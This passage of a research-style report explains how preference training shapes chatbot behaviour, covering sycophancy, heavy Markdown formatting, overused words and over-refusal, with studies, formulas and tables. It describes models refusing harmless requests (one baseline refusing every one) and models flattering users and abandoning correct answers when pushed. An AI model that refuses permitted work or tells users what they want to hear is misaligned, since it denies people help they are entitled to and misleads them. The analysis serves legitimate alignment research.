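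When a reward model was used to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model (best-of-N sampling), answer sycophancy and mimicry fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose. In a second reinforcement-learning run, with a different reward model and a 52-billion-parameter policy, feedback and answer sycophancy rose while mimicry showed no clear trend.

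Mimicry thus moved in opposite directions under the same reward model. This can happen because a reward's effect depends on the starting policy's answers, the prompts, and how strongly training optimizes for the reward. Saying that the reward model favors sycophancy is therefore too coarse. Feedback sycophancy is the only form that rose in both reinforcement-learning runs.

All three forms of sycophancy were present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it during training, but the sycophancy remained. Human preferences can therefore either add sycophancy or fail to remove what is already there.

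### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most prominent case of sycophancy in a deployed product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

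OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised changes to its training techniques and system prompts. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI initially attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second explanation, published on May 2, was more specific about the reward.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

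As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 0.3 lower than a correction and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. Training on the primary signal alone would discourage agreement. If the reward is the sum of the two signals, the agreeing answer scores 0.2 higher than the correction, so training would encourage agreement.

Thumbs data also differs from ordinary preference data. Users rate a single answer to their own prompt, usually without seeing an alternative. Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy in this situation. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

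OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. But users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than the testers' doubts. An A/B test that measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and user preferences is a poor safeguard when the reward is also based on those ratings, because a habit that pleases users improves both the test results and the reward.

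OpenAI's account of the episode is more cautious than the common claim that it proves user feedback makes models sycophantic. The company's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part". It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, nor did it say how much weight the signal had or how much higher it scored agreeing answers. It also said that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode supports a plausible first step in a trace, from the policy's behavior to the reward, but doesn't show which part of the reward was responsible.

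### Do people prefer sycophantic models?

If users like being agreed with, their feedback will keep pushing models toward agreement. The experimental results seem to conflict, mainly because the experiments compare sycophantic models with different alternatives.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants imagined or described a conflict with another person, then received a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsing replies rated them 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. The experiments included no neutral reply because participants in trials often read neutral replies as approval.

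*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral option. Each of 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to cite its objective advice. In a separate three-week experiment, people assigned to the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A rating given right after a conversation would not capture this difference.

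The main evidence against a human preference for sycophancy comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and donations, with advice from either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Of the considerations the chatbots raised, 62% of the ordinary one's and 77% of the sycophantic one's supported what the participant was already inclined to do. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

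In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people use a chatbot based on GPT-5.4-mini to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. The chatbot had either no special instructions, instructions to put accuracy before agreement, or one of two sets of instructions to be sycophantic. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one with no special instructions.

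These results fit the idea that people like a chatbot more as it goes from disapproving to roughly as supportive as ordinary chatbots already are, and that further support makes little difference. People's choice of the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one can fit too, since a chatbot instructed never to take sides is probably less supportive than an ordinary one. The topic may also matter, since people describing a quarrel with a friend may want reassurance more than people choosing an investment do. An accuracy-first chatbot can differ from an ordinary one in warmth as well as honesty, so its lower ratings don't show that people dislike being corrected.

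Even if people's preference for support levels off, a reward model may learn that more support is always better. This could happen if the preference data mostly contrasts blunt answers with supportive ones, because few comparisons would show where raters want the support to stop. None of these studies tested this. They asked people to rate or choose chatbots after whole conversations, and did not train a reward model on the results.

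### How sycophantic models are now

Ordinary models are already quite sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard requests for advice to 54 other models from eight companies, every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it. Sycophancy had not increased significantly among models released since 2024.

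In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini answered 59.6% of questions correctly when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. With instructions to put accuracy first, it answered 81.9% correctly. Much of its sycophancy therefore came from default behavior that a prompt could change, not from missing knowledge.

### Sycophancy before preference training

If human preferences were the main source, models should become much more sycophantic during the training stage that uses them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested this on three open models with released versions from each stage: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The first test measured how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when users objected with increasingly elaborate arguments. The second measured how often it agreed with a user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language research.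 The third measured how much its personal advice validated users, avoided direct guidance and accepted their framing.

Averaged over the three models, the scores were as follows:

| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving up correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
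| Social sycophancy in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points in each model during supervised fine-tuning, by far the largest change. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered or barely changed it in the rest. The average across all nine was a rise of about 0.3 points. The biggest rise after supervised fine-tuning was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with opinions went from 82% to 94% during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that uses no human preferences.

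Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, checked that pushing the activations along it changed the model's sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. In two of the three models, preference data activated it about as strongly on average as fine-tuning data did, but there was much less preference data. The researchers note that a dataset can activate the direction strongly without having caused the sycophancy.

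Earlier studies had located the origin of sycophancy at almost every stage. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. Whether it does depends both on how strongly a user's suggestion influences it and on how firmly it held its answer. They measure the two separately, as differences in log-probability:

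$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer}), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

The model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. If the push is 1.5, a model with a gap of 1 will switch and one with a gap of 3 will not, even though the suggestion influenced both equally. Training that only makes a model more confident would therefore appear to reduce sycophancy.

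Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two behaviors with different origins. The first, deferring to a claim in the prompt, was present in every model straight after pretraining. These models gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from an unreliable source, as expected from training on text in which experts are usually right. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which OLMo 2 started following suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

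The second behavior is backing down when a user objects. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right.", pretrained models largely kept their answers, while every model with further training abandoned them more often. Two of those models had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. When the objection named another answer, most of the models with further training gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model weighing evidence should give up its least confident answers first. A model that has learned from thousands of examples to do what users ask may treat an objection as another request.

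The table above seems to contradict this, because the pretrained models there gave up correct answers most often. But those objections included arguments and citations, which pretrained models also defer to, and pretrained models' answers tend to be less stable to begin with.

In these open models, preference training accounts for little of the sycophancy on average. This is limited evidence about human preferences because, as Lambert observes, no open model comes with fully open human preference data. The results therefore concern preference training in general rather than training on people's choices. They also may not carry over to a commercial model that learns from its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

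Human preferences can also enter earlier, through the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". If the existing model is a chatbot that learned to please raters, the new model can pick up the habit by imitation, and a stage-by-stage comparison will attribute the habit to supervised fine-tuning.

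## Do votes in public chatbot comparisons teach models to format heavily?

OpenAI has not released the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind the GPT-4o episode, but formatting is easier to investigate. Since 2023 the website Arena (earlier Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) has asked the public to vote between chatbots' answers, and it publishes some of the votes. Many of the answers use Markdown, a simple markup that displays as headings, bold text and lists.

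Voters favor formatted answers, and an experiment has shown how a small bias of this kind in preference data can spread to a policy. But the leading developers don't publish their training data, so the claim that Arena's votes taught commercial models to format heavily is still an inference.

### From a vote to a ranking

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor picks one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and then sees the models' names. Votes cast after the names appear don't count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes and over 10 million users a month.

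Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Unlike in reward modeling, each score belongs to a whole chatbot instead of a single answer. The scores use a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Developers can get much of this data. In *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, Arena says it shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers "to help them improve their models". Anyone can download the public releases, such as the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) published with votes and Markdown counts. Arena also trains on votes itself, and in October 2026 it described training image generators on 5 million votes combined with rubric scores, which lifted one open model to second place on its image leaderboard.

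### Taking style out of the ranking

In 2024 Arena's users wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tested whether style was the reason. They added the differences in style between the two answers to the regression that produces the ranking:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

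Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two chatbots' scores. Each $z_k$ measures how much more of a style feature answer A has, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that best fits the votes. The features were length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, $z$ is the difference in tokens divided by the two answers' total, so 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. With these terms in the regression, a chatbot no longer gets a higher score for wins explained by the length or formatting of its answers.

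In the new ranking, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On a set of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had the largest effect, and Markdown had smaller effects.

Arena later also controlled for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this is a raw win rate, so some of the advantage may come from other qualities of the models that tend to write cheerfully.

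Style control now appears to be the default for chat. According to an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard was switched back to the ordinary regression because style affected votes differently there, which implies that other leaderboards used style control. As of April 2026, Arena was publishing its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. A newer adjustment for factual accuracy is optional, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*.

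A developer gains little on a style-controlled ranking by adding headings. But the correction applies only to the ranking, so a reward model trained on the raw votes still learns the preference for headings.

### Do voters value the formatting itself?

In Movva and colleagues' analysis of Arena votes, Markdown formatting raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points with length held fixed. It was present in 45% of the pairs. A formatted answer therefore beats a plain one of the same length about 60% of the time, so the effect of formatting doesn't seem secondary.

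Style control gives each chatbot its own score, so it estimates the effect of headings largely from votes in which a chatbot formats more or less than it usually does. Movva and colleagues didn't account for which chatbot wrote an answer, so if the better chatbots also format more, some of the 19 points reflect their quality. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, and formatting may affect votes more on the questions that remained.

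Other evidence suggests that raters value formatting. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. A single model wrote all the answers, so differences between models can't explain the raters' choices. Raters also chose the more structured version in about nine of ten pairs rewritten by Bharadwaj and colleagues. If that holds for Arena's voters, their votes for heavy formatting mostly reflect a real preference, and a reward model that rewards it has learned their taste correctly.

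That taste isn't universal. An estimated 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs, and the choice between paragraphs and lists divided raters more than any other preference Movva and colleagues found in the dataset. Its standard deviation across raters was 0.42, against 0.22 for the next most divisive preference. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices will favor lists even for people who dislike them. Movva and colleagues suggest learning this one preference separately for each person. Doing so with up to 16 of a rater's conversations improved their predictions of that rater's choices by up to 1.1%.

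Formatting is a bigger problem if it makes people overlook mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This shows that raters can undervalue accuracy, but the study didn't look at headings or lists.

Arena addressed the same worry in July 2026, when it introduced its factual accuracy adjustment. The company defended rewarding style ("Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do") and proposed measuring errors directly instead. It extracted more than a million checkable claims from about 130,000 text battles, had search agents verify them, and gave the results a 25% weight in the ranking. Factual accuracy correlated only weakly with popularity, and most of the top models lost points as the weight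 on accuracy grew. Voters clearly miss or forgive many errors, but the analysis doesn't show whether this is because of the formatting, because they can't check the facts, or because longer answers look more complete.

### A few hundred biased pairs

If a reward model learned exactly the 60% preference for formatted answers and all else were equal, a policy would go from formatting 40% of its answers to formatting about 84% at β = 5, by the same calculation as in the Great Wall example. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the full sequence from data to reward model to policy, using biases they had planted.

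In about 50,000 pairs of answers from Arena, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, and the winners more often contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 had the same preferences, usually more strongly than people did, and it also favored emojis and links, which people did not.

They then built a set of training comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and deleted everything that contained the format they were studying. They added a small number of pairs in which the two answers were the same except that the winner had the format, and trained reward models on the mixture, starting from Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on 200 new pairs that also differed only in the format.

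| Share of planted pairs | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in format, so training can only link the win to the format. The rest of the data has no examples of the format, so nothing in it counteracts this effect. Ordinary votes would teach the preference less efficiently, since formatted answers also differ from plain ones in other ways and sometimes lose.

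In the top row, the reward model trained on comparisons without bold text still preferred it slightly, by a little more than chance would explain with 200 pairs. It may have inherited this preference from its base model, Llama 3, which uses a lot of bold text.

The win rates measure how consistently a reward model favors a format but not by how many points, so the researchers also trained policies. Each reward model ranked five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train a policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt. All four policies trained this way used more bold text and lists than the model they started from, including the one whose reward model was trained without planted pairs. Planted bold pairs increased bold text the most.

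Zhang and colleagues next started from a model that formatted less and compared this one-time training with methods that keep sampling new answers from the changing policy. After one round of repeated DPO on 20,000 prompts, the policy formatted about as heavily as one trained once on 60,000 prompts, and later rounds increased the formatting further. PPO also produced more formatting than one-time DPO. The researchers attribute this to the policy being able to explore and find what the reward model scores highly.

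A looser constraint may also have contributed. Repeated DPO measured each round's KL divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one, and PPO began with a penalty weight of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Both changes let the policy move further from the original, and the covariance formula predicts stronger traits under weaker penalties even if exploration makes no difference.

Deleting every training pair with bold text or lists was a poor remedy because it removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy on the RewardBench tests. It worked better to train the reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalize any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. The share of test pairs in which the bold version scored higher fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the equivalent share for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, with almost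 no loss of accuracy. The researchers used a corrected reward model to rank existing chatbots but did not report training a policy on it.

Newer reward models don't all share this bias. Skywork-V2-8B, as noted earlier, favored lists for how-to questions but not in general.

### Building a model for the voters

Developers have a commercial reason to please Arena's voters. In April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick but entered a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, on Arena's leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 battle results, promised to add the public version, and changed its rules.

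The experimental version was one of the models that fell when Arena controlled for tone, emojis and formatting, so its style accounted for part of its popularity. Meta customized the model for human preference in general, and its method is not public. The experimental version differed from the one Meta released, so the episode shows that a developer tuned a chatbot for voters, but not that the tuning changed the released model.

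Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this was part of a wider practice. The researchers, many of them at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, analyzed 2 million battles involving 243 models. They identified 27 unreleased variants that Meta had tested privately before the Llama 4 launch, and 10 from Google. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best score.

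This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, and part of the gain is luck. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Voters can also influence a product without anyone training on their votes, if the developer chooses which variant to release by its score. When the candidates differ in how much they format, releasing the one voters like best will tend to give users heavier formatting.

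Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training on Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena, and compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 hard Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
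| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, dropped slightly. The researchers conclude that the gains were specific to Arena.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from formatting. The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning, so it learned from examples, not from which answers had won. It may have benefited from familiar questions, since more than 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month. GPT-4o judged the answers in place of human voters. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the bold version in 89.5% of the pairs that Zhang and colleagues built to differ only in bold text. If GPT-4o shares that preference, a model that had only picked up the formatting of Arena's answers would have won more often. Counting headings and lists in the three models' answers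 would help settle this, but Singh and colleagues report no such count.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score and limit private testing. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company said it planned improvements. Its 2026 policy still lets developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw them, but the option is open to all developers. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model collects enough new votes after its release. New votes remove the luck in a variant's first score, but a variant that voters really prefer, including for its formatting, keeps its advantage.

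Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They think developers probably use this data, even if only to decide how to weight other training sources or to write similar examples. That is a reasonable inference from the incentives, but it isn't evidence about any particular model. A chatbot may also format heavily because its supervised fine-tuning used examples written by an earlier chatbot.

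LMArena examined data up to July 2025 and found that the weights its regression gave to style features were fairly stable over time, so there is little sign that voters' preference for formatting has weakened. Heavy formatting hasn't disappeared from models either. In *Legal Research Bench*, for example, headings accounted for part of the extra length of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. That is one model on one kind of task, so it doesn't show whether newer models in general format more or less than those of 2024.

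### Characteristic words

Chatbots are also known for overusing certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, traced this habit to human feedback. They first used Meta's Llama to identify words whose overuse could have come from preference training. They then recreated the rating stage of that training with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained such words.

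The second part matters most because it tests people's choices directly instead of inferring them from the finished model. It suggests that raters really do have this preference, as they do for lists. But paid raters may have different tastes from chatbot users, which Juzek and Ward identify as a possible source of the problem. A word that makes one paragraph look polished to a rater can irritate a user who sees it in every answer. Pairwise ratings don't capture that irritation because each rater sees only a couple of answers at a time.

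Researchers have extended the explanation to whole constructions, with less evidence. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overused pattern "not X but Y" and attributes it to marketing copy in web text and to human feedback, which it considers probably the decisive cause. But the paper acknowledges that it extrapolates from research on single words. It compares human writing with writing from post-trained models, so its measurements can't show which stage of training introduced the pattern. A first test would be to compare a model's use of the pattern before and after preference training. A second would be to ask raters to choose between versions with and without it.

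## Why do some models refuse harmless requests or answer evasively?

Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests or answering them evasively, usually comes from how the reward balances helpfulness and safety. Developers score answers for both because they want a model to help people but also to turn down someone who is planning a poisoning. The model refuses too much when safety outweighs helpfulness on requests that pose no danger.

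The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = h(x,y) + w\,s(x,y)$$

Here $h$ is the helpfulness score, $s$ is the safety score and $w$ is the weight on safety. Suppose one user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a program) and another asks how to kill a neighbor. For both questions, the helpfulness score is 1.0 higher for a full answer than for a refusal. The safety score is 2.0 higher for a refusal on the neighbor question and, because of the word "kill", 0.4 higher for a refusal on the programming question. Refusing therefore earns the higher total reward on the neighbor question when $w$ is above 0.5, and on the programming question when $w$ is above 2.5, so any weight in between handles both correctly. If the safety score favored refusal by 2.0 on both questions, no weight would handle both correctly.

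A model that over-refuses may have been trained with too much weight on safety, or with a safety score that reacts to the wrong things. Comparing each score for answers and refusals to harmless prompts shows which is the cause.

### Crowdworkers who chose the more harmful answer

Anthropic ran into this problem while building HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, which was then treated as the rejected one. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other.

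Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores had risen to the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Refusing is probably easier to learn than being helpful, since it only requires recognizing a harmful request. The KL penalty did little to slow this because its weight was 0.001.

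The data also contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. After each comparison the conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so sophisticated replies were rare beyond the first turn. If "I can't answer that" is the least harmful reply available, a model can't learn from the comparisons to explain its objection or talk the user out of the plan. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also recommended asking crowdworkers to choose the best answer instead of the worst.

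Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) more bluntly attributed the problem to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. These ratings reflect the crowdworkers' preferences only in a narrow sense, because they had been asked which reply was more harmful and would seldom pick an evasive one. Across HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. A count over the whole dataset would therefore suggest that raters dislike evasion, and would miss the prompts on which evasive answers win.

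In Constitutional AI, a language model first criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers according to written principles, and the developers trained it to imitate the rewrites. For reinforcement learning, a language model rather than people then chose between pairs of answers to harmful prompts by applying one of the principles. People still made the helpfulness comparisons.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than earlier models that were similarly helpful. But Anthropic had now told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Part of the gain probably came from this new instruction, which penalized the older models' evasive answers.

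### A switch and a moving weight

Meta kept two reward models for Llama 2 (2023), one for safety ($r_s$) and one for helpfulness ($r_h$), and used a rule to switch between them:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } r_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. Meta tagged prompts likely to draw out unsafe answers as safety prompts. For these, only the safety score counted, so a useless refusal could score as well as a careful answer. For other prompts, the helpfulness score counted unless an answer looked unsafe.

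This rule has no weight to adjust, but Meta did vary the amount of safety data used in training. Adding more made unsafe answers rarer and refusals of harmless requests more common. The model still refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but it refused harmless prompts that sounded dangerous much more often.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) made harm a constraint. Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model $r$ on the first set of judgments and a cost model $c$ on the second. Leaving out the KL penalty, training then solves

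$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu \ge 0}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mu\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - C\Big)$$

where $C$ is the highest average cost that the developer accepts. The weight $\mu$ rises while the policy's average cost is above $C$ and falls when it is below. The researchers also tried fixed weights. Very small ones made the policy helpful but harmful, very large ones made it safe but unhelpful, and those in between still did worse than the moving weight.

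The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so very safe replies to some prompts, such as bland refusals, can offset harmful replies to others and help the policy stay under the limit.

### Scoring an answer by rules

OpenAI tried to specify exactly when and how a model should refuse. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons that contained no unsafe requests. They added a second score to it:

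$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_h(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it contains a short apology, criticizes the user or includes disallowed content. Which statements count in a response's favor depends on the request. A request for criminal advice calls for a brief apology and a refusal, a message about self-harm calls for sympathy, and a harmless request calls for an answer.

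To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. They then minimized

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + r_{\text{total}}(x, y_{\text{worse}}) - r_{\text{total}}(x, y_{\text{better}})\big)$$

averaged over pairs, which pushes each better answer at least one point above each worse one. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the instructions for the grading model.

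As a baseline, the researchers trained a policy on human safety comparisons, and its first version refused every harmless request in the evaluation. They traced this to the data. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a low-rated refusal, so the comparisons contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. A policy that refused everything therefore lost little on harmless prompts and scored well on harmful ones.

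The safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, yet their imbalance was enough to make the policy refuse everything. The refusals can be traced through the reward model's scores to a specific gap in the comparisons. To fill it, the researchers replaced one of the poorer answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 and retrained. The new policy no longer refused everything.

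The corrected policy was still overcautious. When researchers judged answers without knowing which model had written them, it produced no disallowed content but refused 15% of harmless requests. The rule-based policy failed in each of these ways about 3% of the time. A policy trained only for helpfulness refused 2% of harmless requests and produced disallowed content in 6% of its answers. On XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the corrected policy refused only 4.5%, so the measured refusal rate depends heavily on the prompts.

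Mu and colleagues also varied the method on a smaller policy, with these results:

| Reward or training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Human safety comparisons | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Rules with fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Rules with weights set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| The same hand-set weights, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% |
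| Fitted rules, no helpfulness score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Fitted rules, no fine-tuning on ideal answers first | 95.8% | 88.8% |

The published table seems to have its two column headings swapped for these rows, so the columns here follow the paper's text. The standard errors are 2 points or less. The fourth and fifth rows differ only in the weight given to the rules. Increasing that weight tenfold cut disallowed answers from 3.8% to 1.4% and raised over-refusals from 9.7% to 12.3%.

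Giving the rules more weight led to more refusals, even though the rules penalize refusing harmless requests. Sorting errors may be one reason. Software sorted the prompts by the kind of response they called for, and people agreed with it on only 90% of the prompts it marked for refusal. The rules may therefore have required refusals of some requests that people considered harmless, and a larger weight would enforce those mistakes more strongly.

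Over-refusals also became less common with larger, more accurate grading models. The smallest judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%. An inaccurate grader corresponds to the second possibility in the opening example, a safety score that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human comparisons reduced over-refusals by 16 points but also let through somewhat more disallowed content.

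### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Rules of this kind still start from a decision about whether to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI dropped that decision for GPT-5. They found that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, gave full technical details when a user asked in neutral terms how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the wording sounded more suspicious, it refused to give the same information. The new training judges the answer instead of guessing the user's intent, and it multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

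$$r(x,y) = h(x,y)\cdot s(x,y)$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that follows the content policy, 0 for a serious violation and between 0 and 1 for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. An unexplained refusal is safe but earns almost no reward because its helpfulness score is low.

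The following invented scores compare the product with a sum that weights safety at 2.5:

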